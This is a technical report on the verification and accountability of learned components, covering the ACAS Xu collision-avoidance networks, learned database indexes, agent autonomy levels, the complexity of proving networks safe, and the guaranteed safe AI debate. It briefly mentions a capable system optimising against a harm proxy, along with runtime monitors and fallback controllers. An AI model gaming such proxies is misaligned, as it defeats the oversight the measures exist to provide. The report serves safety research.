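# Accountability and Verification for Decisions Made by Learned Components in Automated Software

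## How learned components make and carry out decisions in software

A learned component is a part of a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Some learned components only sort or label things for a person to look at. Others decide what the program does next without anyone's approval, such as which way an aircraft should turn, how a database should run a query, or whether a payment goes out. These components raise the questions of whether anyone can show beforehand that they will behave as intended (verification) and who must explain an action and bear its consequences when it goes wrong (accountability). In this report, the developer builds or trains the component, and the deployer puts it to work and grants it permissions. One company can be both.

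Deciding and executing are separate events in these programs. A learned component makes a decision when its output determines what will happen, and the program executes that decision when ordinary code turns the output into an effect. Until then, the output is only numbers or text in memory. The action boundary is the point in the code where the output becomes an effect outside the model, such as a payment or a deletion. A runtime check is ordinary code that inspects a proposed action before it takes effect and allows or blocks it.

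### A collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, whose version for airliners is due to replace their current equipment. Its designers first framed an encounter between two aircraft as a mathematical decision problem, computed a score for every manoeuvre in every situation, and stored the scores in a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Even after they thinned the table by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained a 2.4 MB neural network to imitate the table. The training data were the designers' own optimised scores at 120 million grid points, not records of real flights.

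*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how a prototype turns seven inputs into a steering advisory. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two select one of 45 small networks. That network takes the other five and returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. Ordinary code then picks the advisory with the lowest score. The action boundary is where the program passes this advisory to whoever or whatever steers the aircraft.

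The written code selects the option with the lowest score, which is a convention. In the version Julian and colleagues describe, the code selects the highest score. A programmer who confused the two conventions would send aircraft the wrong way without changing the network.

Written code also alters the scores. If the previous advisory was a turn and straight flight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other, the code penalizes "clear of conflict" so that the alert does not end too early. Julian and colleagues at first included this penalty in the training data, but the network fitted the sudden jump in scores badly. They then trained the network on the smoother scores without the penalty and had ordinary code apply it afterwards, so examining the network alone will not reveal the rule.

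The designers thus chose the training data, the penalties and the 4,000-foot threshold. They also fixed the list of five advisories the network can output, which is the closest thing it has to permissions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) later added a fallback, a small table of the inputs on which the network's answer differs from the original table's. The code checks this small table first and runs the network only if the input isn't there. In the best configurations, the network reproduces at least 97% of the original table and the stored exceptions cover the rest. The work used simplified, open-source versions, which remain proofs of concept.

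### Learned parts inside a database

Databases use learned components for the more routine task of finding where a record is stored, which is the job of an index. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) points out that any index is already a kind of model, since it takes a key and returns a position. If a million records have consecutive keys starting at 1,000,000, simple arithmetic shows that key 1,000,009 is at position 10. Real keys are less regular, so a trained model predicts an approximate position and ordinary search code checks the positions around it. While building the index, the program runs the model on every stored key and records its largest errors, which determine how far the search must reach. The designer also sets an error threshold, which was 64 or 128 positions in one of the paper's experiments. If a model's error exceeds that threshold,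 the program replaces the model with a conventional index called a B-tree.

Searching near a predicted position is much slower on disk than in memory. In *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database*, Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues (2020) tested a learned index in Google's Bigtable storage system and avoided this search by storing each record in whichever block the model predicted. A poor model then makes the blocks uneven in size, but it cannot point to the wrong block. This layout provides that guarantee without requiring proof that the model is accurate.

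A size estimator predicts how many rows each step of a query will produce, and the database uses these predictions to choose how to run the query. A bad estimate makes the query slow but leaves the answer unchanged. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, developed and deploys a learned estimator called ByteCard. *ByteCard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has produced millions of estimates in daily operation. Its first training data are samples the system draws from the company's tables at quiet hours. A monitoring program then generates test queries, runs them to obtain the true row counts, and measures each model's error. If a model still exceeds the engineers' error threshold after several trials, ByteCard goes back to traditional methods for that table. The monitor leaves out models that combine several tables, because computing the true counts would take too much computation.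 For those, ByteDance relies on the underlying single-table models being sound.

A model that passed last month may fail today because the data have changed. Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026), in *SWatcher+*, found that operators commonly retrain at fixed intervals and have little guidance on how long the interval should be. Their system keeps exact counts for the parts of queries where a wrong estimate would noticeably worsen the plan, and uses them instead of the model's estimates. When it is tracking too many such cases, it automatically triggers retraining under a policy that people set.

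### Language-model agents

A language model is a network trained on text to produce more text. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, step after step. Lassiter and Bent (2026) document in *Defining AI Agents* that usage of the term "agent" varies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools.

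When a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice, the surrounding program gives the model the request, the invoice and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name (here, a payment function) and its arguments (the payee and the amount). No money moves until code reads the call, applies whatever runtime checks the deployer has installed, and sends the order to the bank with the user's credentials. Sending the order is the action boundary. The bank's reply then goes back to the model as new input, and the cycle starts again.

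Control is spread more widely here than in the aircraft or the database. The model's developer chose the training data, which the deployer may never have seen. The deployer chooses the agent's tools and credentials, which are its permissions. The deployer also sets any threshold, such as the amount above which a person must approve a payment, and the fallback, which may be to refuse, stop, or hand the task back to the user. The model can name any payee and any sum unless code restricts the arguments, rather than choosing from five fixed outputs.

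### Degrees of autonomy

A learned component can have many degrees of autonomy between giving advice and acting without approval. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts the classic scale, ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. At the lowest level, a person does everything. Around the middle, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and one level higher it goes ahead unless the person vetoes in time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without involving anyone. The scale is still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), for example, matches its own five levels against it.

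For agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on demand while the user directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user, who can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
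| 4 | Approver | Asks for a go-ahead only in specified risky situations |
| 5 | Observer | Acts on its own while the user monitors |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. A designer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends largely on the tools the agent can use. An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has much autonomy and little agency. By these definitions, a database's size estimator is about as autonomous as software can be, but its mistakes usually just slow a query. The level of autonomy is therefore little help in judging danger unless one also knows the system's permissions. One weakness of Level 4 is that somebody must list the risky situations in advance, and an action that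 nobody thought to list goes through unapproved.

### Specification, testing and proof

A specification states exactly what a system must or must not do. For neural networks it usually has two parts, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call a pre-condition and a post-condition. The pre-condition gives a range of inputs, and the post-condition gives a requirement that the output must satisfy for every input in that range. For example, one specification that Katz and colleagues wrote for ACAS Xu says roughly that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" (where low scores are good) must stay below a fixed limit.

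Testing checks a system on sample inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the system meets its specification on every input covered. Earlier work had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient because the network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so a fault can lie between any two tested inputs. When the number of inputs is finite, testing them all amounts to a proof. Christensen and colleagues check their networks this way at every point of a grid, although real aircraft mostly fly between the grid points.

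A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since one that always answers "unknown" is sound. Soundness can also fail in practice. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verifiers made for ordinary software struggle with neural network code and sometimes produce incorrect results.

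Suppose a payment routine refuses any amount that exceeds the balance and otherwise subtracts it. The specification requires that a balance that starts at zero or more never drops below zero. The proof has one case for each branch of the rule. If the routine refuses, the balance doesn't change. If it subtracts, the amount was no larger than the balance, so the remainder is at least zero. The proof follows the structure of the rule, which the programmer wrote with this property in mind.

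Each ACAS Xu network has 300 internal nodes. Every node adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. This arithmetic is simple, but no node contains a rule such as "turn right if the intruder comes from the left", because training set the weights to fit the table as a whole. With no written reasoning to follow, a verifier must work through the combined effect of all the nodes. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between explicit rules and learning as a compromise, since rule-based systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better.

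Someone also has to supply the specification. The original table can serve as the specification for ACAS Xu. For the database networks, whose outputs "can be arbitrary", Ladner and colleagues list limits on the prediction error and, for size estimators, the requirement that a larger input yield a larger output. Nobody has a comparable specification of what an agent should do with every possible invoice. A deployer can still specify limits on the agent's actions, for instance that no payment above a set sum goes out without approval. Ordinary code enforces that limit, so a proof can cover it just as it covered the balance.

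### Four meanings of responsibility

Suppose a storage company lets an agent delete expired accounts without approval, and the agent deletes the archive of a customer who has paid. Causal responsibility covers everything that contributed to the loss, including the model's output, the code that ran the deletion, and the manager who granted the permission. It doesn't imply blame, since a flood that destroyed the archive would also be a cause. Moral responsibility is about whether a person deserves blame, which depends on what they knew and could control. A manager who had seen the agent confuse accounts before deserves more blame than one who had no warning. Accountability is the obligation to explain the deletion and bear its consequences. The company may owe this to the customer even if none of its staff is to blame. To explain the deletion, it will need a trace, which is the recorded sequence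 of the system's inputs, outputs and actions. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty, and whether the company is liable depends on the applicable law.

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, no responsible person can be found. The paper compares the agent to a ship. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship whose owner is out of reach and sell it to pay a claim, though nobody thinks the ship has a mind. The paper proposes that a court could likewise seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its software. That would deal with the consequences, at least as long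 as the agent had money to seize, but the victim would still lack an explanation. Providing one would require a trace and somebody able to read it.

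## What theory says about proving a learned component safe

Checking a network against a specification made of a pre-condition and a post-condition is what computer scientists call the reachability problem. The task is to decide whether the network maps any input in a given region to an output in a forbidden region. Any such input is a concrete case in which the network breaks the specification, and if there is none, the network meets the specification on every input in the region. For the ACAS Xu rule about a distant, much slower aircraft, the input region contains every such encounter, and the forbidden outputs are those in which the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds the limit.

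Most of the results below concern networks whose nodes, like those in ACAS Xu, compute max(0, s) for a weighted sum s, a function called ReLU. The regions can each be described by a list of linear inequalities, such as "distance at least 10 km and speed at most 100 metres per second".

### Why the problem is NP-complete

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the length and the time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, or polynomially. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything else in NP. (This has nothing to do with a verifier being complete.)

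Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. The claim was correct, but their proofs of NP membership and NP-hardness each had a gap. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired both in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

One half of the proof has to show that the problem belongs to NP. Anyone can check a bad input by running the network on it, but a bad input can serve as the certificate only if it is short. Inputs are real numbers, which may need endlessly many digits, and Katz and colleagues gave no argument that a short bad input always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list recording whether each ReLU node is active (it passes on its sum) or inactive (it passes on zero). Once the list is fixed, every node is a linear formula in the inputs, and so is the whole network. Requiring each node to be in its listed state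 adds more linear inequalities. Together with the inequalities for the two regions, they form a linear program whose solutions are bad inputs, and known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time.

In the proof, the difficulty comes from the nodes' states rather than the inputs. An ACAS Xu network with 300 nodes has 2^300 possible combinations of node states, roughly 10^90. If the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed bound, a program can solve the problem in polynomial time by trying every combination.

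The other half has to show that reachability is at least as hard as everything else in NP. For this it is enough to translate one problem already known to be NP-complete, and the usual choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true at once. Sälzer and Lange write true as 1 and false as 0 and build a network out of small parts:

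- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "a or b or c" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0.
- A final node adds up the clauses. With m clauses, the total is m only if every clause is true.

The forbidden output is a total of m, so the network has a bad input exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

This works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network also accepts values such as 0.4. Linear inequalities cannot exclude the values in between, because any inequalities that hold at both 0 and 1 also hold everywhere between them. Katz and colleagues therefore attached a detector to each input, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1) for some tiny ε. They meant its output to be between 0 and ε only when x was close to 0 or 1, but it gives 0 at x = 2ε and lets through every x between 0 and 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*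 (2022), Sälzer and Lange replaced it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the detector differently in a later version of their paper, but left the gap about short inputs open. Sälzer and Lange closed that gap by deriving from their own proof that whenever a bad input exists, a short one does too.

Restricting the problem to simpler networks mostly does not avoid NP-completeness. The problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It also stays NP-complete if every node has at most two inputs with non-zero weights, or if all the weights come from three values, one negative, one zero and one positive.

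### What this does and does not imply

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and whether P equals NP is an open question. If the two differ, as most complexity theorists expect, no verifier is sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. A tool builder then has to either let the tool return "unknown" or accept that it will sometimes run for a very long time. If P equals NP, this obstacle disappears.

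NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with network size, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have a fixed size, and we cannot predict from theory alone whether answering a given question about them will take a minute or a century.

A developer who claims that a network is safe may have to provide far more evidence than a critic who claims that it is unsafe. The critic needs only one bad input, which is a short proof of danger. The developer has to show that the network is safe on every input, and there is no obvious short proof of that. Unless NP equals coNP, which is another open question, some safe networks have no short proof of safety at all.

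### Networks that run in a loop

A controller's output changes the situation, and the new situation becomes its next input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a minimal version of this loop. Their network has at most four nodes per layer. It takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four more, which become its next input. They ask whether any starting point in a given box leads into a forbidden box within T rounds.

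The problem's complexity depends on how T, the bound on the number of rounds, is written. In unary notation, a bound of a million takes a million tally marks, so the input grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The problem is then NP-complete, as it is for a single pass. In binary notation, a million takes only 20 digits, so a short input can cover exponentially many rounds, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP with exponentially long certificates and checking times. NEXP-complete problems are known to lie outside P, whether or not P equals NP. If the number of rounds is unbounded, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs.

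The reason is that a network this small can imitate any computer program. Bournez and colleagues start from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. One of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the machine's reading head, another stores the machine's internal state and the tape to the right, and a third is scratch space. The tape's symbols become digits in base 4, with only 1 and 3 allowed. This leaves a gap between numbers that start with different symbols, so a continuous function can tell them apart. Multiplying by 4 moves the tape along by one cell. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches the forbidden box then means deciding whether a program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general. This holds even when the starting box is a single point.

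In 1991, Siegelmann and Sontag built Turing machines out of looping networks. When the input is in the starting state, their construction works only for numbers that are valid codes. Verification questions are about boxes, and valid codes are so thinly scattered that every ordinary box is full of invalid numbers. Bournez and colleagues therefore use their fourth number as a flag, which turns positive when the network reads a digit other than 1 or 3 and never returns to zero. The forbidden box requires a flag of zero, so an invalid starting point cannot produce a false alarm.

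For controllers, the theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given looping network stays safe forever. A particular controller may still be verifiable, and real systems only partly meet the theorem's conditions.

The arithmetic has to be exact, because each move of the tape multiplies any rounding error by four and an approximate simulation soon becomes wrong. A real computer that stores each of the four numbers in 32 bits has 2^128 possible states, so the loop must eventually repeat a state. This makes the question decidable in principle, though there are too many states to list.

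The loop also takes no outside input, whereas a real controller reads its sensors at every step, and its output changes the motion of an aircraft or car, which affects the next readings. Applying the theorem therefore requires treating the controller and its surroundings as one system. A verification problem broad enough to include the networks of Bournez and colleagues is at least as hard as theirs, but the physics of a particular aircraft may be much easier to analyze than an arbitrary Turing machine. Their construction also increases the distances between points. They believe, but have not proved, that loops that never move two points further apart avoid the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases.

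Engineers can work within this limit in two ways. If an encounter between two aircraft lasts at most 50 advisories, they can chain 50 copies of the network into one long network and return to the ordinary reachability problem, provided that their model of the aircraft's motion is also piecewise linear. Bournez and colleagues conclude that verification gets harder with depth or the number of steps, but not with width. To prove safety for all future time, engineers can look for a region that contains every starting point and no forbidden state, then check that the system can never leave it in one step. Because of undecidability, no procedure can find such a region, or another proof of safety, for every safe system.

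Language-model agents also run in a loop, but they receive fresh input from their tools each round, and their networks use an operation called attention that the theorem doesn't cover. Bournez and colleagues extend part of their result to networks with smooth functions in place of ReLU. The problem for a single pass is again NP-complete with six nodes per layer and a tolerance around the forbidden region.

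### Low-precision arithmetic

Many deployed networks calculate with low-precision numbers to save time and memory. Tesla, for example, designed the hardware for one version of its Autopilot to run 8-bit networks. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) prove that verifying such networks against linear inequalities is still NP-complete, even though the networks use only finitely many numbers. The reduction from 3-SAT used in the proof needs only simple weights such as 0, ½ and 1, which practically every number format can represent exactly.

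Earlier, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying a quantized network is PSPACE-hard when the specification can refer to individual bits of the output. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP and is probably larger. Alsmann and colleagues argue that the added difficulty comes from the richer specification language, and that many readers wrongly attributed it to the coarse arithmetic.

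Theorems on low-precision networks show that verification becomes PSPACE-complete only when the specification is bit-level and the number of bits is a separate part of the input. If the network's weights are already in low precision, the problem is NP-complete even with bit-level specifications. If the specification is linear, it is NP-complete even when the number of bits is a separate input. The PSPACE-completeness result covers fixed-point numbers and floating-point numbers with a fixed range of exponents. For floating-point numbers in general, the exact difficulty is open and lies somewhere between PSPACE and NEXP. The increase in difficulty also depends on bit-widths that can be exponentially larger than the notation for them, whereas real hardware uses 8, 16 or 32 bits. For practical purposes, then, low-precision networks are as hard to verify as exact ones, although a proof about the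 exact network may not carry over to the rounded one.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, in which each position in a text draws on the others through attention. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformer encoders that read a whole text and accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. They ask whether there is any text that a given encoder accepts. A developer who wants to show that a filter never accepts a malformed message has to answer a question of this kind.

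| Conditions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Texts of any length, exact numbers | Undecidable |
| Texts of any length, precision that grows slowly with the text | Undecidable |
| Maximum length, in unary notation | NP-complete |
| Maximum length, in binary notation | NEXP-complete |
| Fixed number of bits, position codes that repeat | Decidable, at most NEXP |
| Fixed number of bits, any position codes | Decidable, at least as hard as NEXP |

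The undecidable cases require position codes that grow without limit and a form of attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. Deployed models have a maximum text length and a fixed number of bits, so the lower rows of the table describe them better. Chatbots, which produce text as well as read it, generally use a different type of transformer, so the results don't automatically apply to them. Sälzer and colleagues left out models that combine an encoder with a text-producing decoder because they are so expressive that nearly every such question about them is undecidable.

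A decidable property can still be impractical to verify if the only method is to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier which can only query a model from outside must, in the worst case, query it on all of them. They propose translating the model into a weighted automaton, an older and simpler kind of machine that verification tools can analyse. So far the translation covers only transformers with one layer. It also requires the model's outputs on all pairs of strings up to a chosen length, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with that length. Because they check the match between model and automaton by sampling, the method gives statistical assurance rather than a proof.

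### The specification gap

Every result so far assumes that somebody has written down the two regions. That is feasible for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. The input to a camera system is a long list of pixel brightnesses, and nobody can write "this is a pedestrian" as a formula over that list. If somebody could, the program would not need a trained network. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe the general mismatch between safety requirements, which are about the positions and movements of objects, and the network, which works on pixels and on internal features that have no agreed meaning.

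People can instead write a robustness specification. They take one photograph that a person has labelled, let every pixel vary by a small amount, and require the component's label to stay the same. This is a reachability problem, which a verifier can try to solve. But the proof covers only that photograph and its near-copies, not a different pedestrian in a different street, and it relies on the original label being correct.

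"Acts as the user intended" is harder still, because the intention is not even in the input. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, so the specification would need a detailed model of both. It could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

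A measurable proxy for harm may work until a capable system starts to optimise against it, at which point the proxy stops tracking actual harm (Goodhart's law). Learning the specification from human judgements is also difficult, because several specifications can fit the same judgements equally well, even with unlimited data.

It sometimes helps to specify the whole system instead of the learned part. "The car never hits a pedestrian" is a statement about positions and speeds, so engineers can formalise it even though they cannot formalise what counts as correct recognition. The proof then needs an assumption about the recogniser, for instance that it reports every pedestrian within 50 metres. Zheng and colleagues want developers to write such assumptions into an explicit contract. Along with the label "pedestrian", the recogniser would supply its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions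 under which it is reliable, and it would report "unknown" when those conditions fail. Zheng and colleagues accept that the link between symbols and physical things will often stay incomplete in an open environment. A cap on an agent's payments is also only a partial specification.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to close the gap with a family of methods they call guaranteed safe AI. A system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

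A safety proof needs a world model because harm happens after the output. Without one, a verifier can prove that a medical system never recommends more than 50 milligrams of a drug, but not that 50 milligrams is safe for the patient.

The proposal also avoids some of the hardness results. If ordinary code holds back each output until the verifier has approved it, the verifier only has to check one proposed action at a time and doesn't have to analyse the network. This runtime check comes with a proof, and a program of only a few hundred lines can check a finished proof, so people would not need to understand either the network or the proof.

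The safety proof then depends on the world model. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers and for self-driving cars in known conditions. For systems that deal with people, markets or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machines will have to learn much of the model from data, preferably in a form that experts can audit. In their proposal, the model would list a range of possible human behaviour rather than predict what people do, and the specification would have to hold for the whole range. This is prudent, but the wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. For example, a car could hardly move if it had to allow for every pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment.

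Critics have attacked this part of the proposal. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, while physics, chemistry and biology offer nothing like a complete set of rules for the situations that matter. It concludes that strong guarantees against the major threats from AI are not near. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, later replied to a range of critics and singled out these two critiques as the most substantive.

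In the original paper, Dalrymple and colleagues already give the core of a defence. They argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can dispute them. Testing also relies on assumptions, and it is weakest against an attacker who is better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The model can also include the probability that it is wrong. If that probability is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

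That formula makes clear how quickly a guarantee weakens over repeated steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guaranteed probability of safety after a thousand steps is 37%. Another of their replies is less convincing. They reason that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans would need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. But a verifier can't use a model buried in a network's weights, and its existence doesn't show that people could write down or audit an equivalent.

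The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks than their papers' titles suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues list several tasks they consider within reach, including building machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof can establish that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list. But whether a new sequence would be dangerous is a question of biology, and Dickson's objection applies fully to it.

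In more recent work, from October 2026, Zheng and colleagues treat the world model as a boundary where checking can take place, not as the truth about the world. In their design, a monitor watches for broken assumptions while the system runs, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitor finds one. Dalrymple and colleagues had also recommended monitoring and a backup system. With these in place, safety depends less on the world model being right and more on detecting its errors in time.

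### Typical networks

Sälzer and Lange remark that networks in practical use easily meet the structural conditions for hardness. This applies to the whole class of such networks and doesn't imply that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The proofs use networks whose weights mathematicians chose to encode logic problems and Turing machines. Training arrives at weights differently, and Bournez and colleagues say that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

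The number of unstable neurons, those that are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others, may be a better measure of difficulty than width or depth. Suppose a quick calculation shows that 280 of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network keep the same state throughout the region. The remaining 20 allow 2^20 combinations, which leaves about a million linear programs to solve instead of 10^90. Shrinking the input region can only reduce the number of unstable neurons, so the same network may be easy to verify over a small region and hopeless over a large one.

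Developers can try to train networks that are easier to verify, though this may have drawbacks. Bournez and colleagues suggest that limiting how far a network can stretch distances might keep loops out of the undecidable cases. Agarwal and colleagues warn that applying such limits to a whole transformer reduces the selective attention that makes it useful and still yields only weak certificates. Bournez and colleagues also list among their open problems how the difficulty of verification depends on the number of unstable neurons. The way to find out how many neurons remain unstable in a particular trained network, over a region that matters to the deployer, is to run a verifier on it.

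## What verification tools can prove in benchmark tests

To check a region of inputs, a verifier calculates lower and upper limits on the value of every node that hold for all inputs in the region. If the limits on the output exclude the forbidden values, the verifier has proved the property. If they don't, the verifier has to find tighter limits or divide the region into cases. Almost all the tools below work this way, and a network with two ReLU nodes is enough to show the steps.

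### Bounds on a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

The output y is the distance between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. Ordinary code raises an alarm if y exceeds 1.5, so the alarm never goes off. A verifier has to derive this from the weights.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a lower and upper bound for each node. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1, as does h2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak to rule out an alarm. Each interval is correct, but the sum allows h1 and h2 to both be 1 at the same time. This is impossible because h1 is positive only when x1 is larger than x2, and h2 only when x2 is larger than x1.

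Interval bounds discard connections between nodes, and the loss compounds as networks get deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced tighter bounds with intervals in parts of some test networks. The final bounds changed by less than 6 in networks with four layers and by 750 or more in a network with six.

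Linear relaxation preserves the connections. For each node, the verifier stores one linear formula in the inputs that is never below the node's value and another that is never above it. Suppose the sum s entering a ReLU node lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The graph of max(0, s) then has a kink at zero, and the straight line u(s − l)/(u − l) joins its two ends and never dips below it. Here l is −1 and u is 1, so the line is ½(s + 1), which gives

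- h1 ≤ ½(x1 − x2 + 1)
- h2 ≤ ½(x2 − x1 + 1)

When the verifier adds these two lines, x1 and x2 cancel and only y ≤ 1 remains, so the alarm can't go off. The best-known method of this kind is CROWN. A later version, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lower lines to make the bounds as tight as it can.

### Splitting into cases

Linear relaxation can still fail on other questions about the same network. Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed x1 + x2. The network meets this requirement because neither input is negative. But when both inputs are 0, the specification requires y to be 0, while the linear bound still allows it to be 1. The verifier cannot prove the property from this bound, and it cannot find a counterexample because none exists.

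Branch and bound resolves this by splitting on the state of a node. If x1 is at least x2, then h2 is 0 and y is x1 − x2, which is no more than x1 + x2. If x2 is larger, the same argument works with the inputs swapped. The two cases cover every input, so they prove the property. With the split, the interval method also works on the alarm question, because in each case one node is 0 and the other is at most 1, so y ≤ 1.

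One split was enough because fixing the state of one node also fixed the other. In a larger network, every unstable node can double the number of cases. Ten independent copies of the small network, with their outputs summed, have 1,024 combinations of signs, and thirty copies have more than a billion. Branch and bound avoids many of these cases by calculating bounds for a case first and splitting it further only if the bounds are too weak. The tool NeuralSAT also records impossible combinations of node states and skips every later case that contains them.

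The number of unstable nodes depends partly on how the network is written. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network to have more unstable nodes while computing exactly the same function. The extra unstable nodes make the same property harder to prove.

The leading tools calculate bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU) and are limited by its memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 GB to bound a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 nodes. They found that once splitting starts, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the network's weights.

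### ACAS Xu since 2017

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 ACAS Xu networks, including the "clear of conflict" rule for a distant, much slower aircraft. Verifiers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on a single network each, for a total of 186 checks.

In the original work, answering a question took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45. Some of the speedup presumably comes from hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with GPUs.

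Splitting matters a great deal here. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for a bad input and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold.

The verifier found that the network violates the property in the other 47 cases, a quarter of the ACAS Xu questions. A question counts as "solved" whether the verifier proves that the network satisfies the property or that it violates it.

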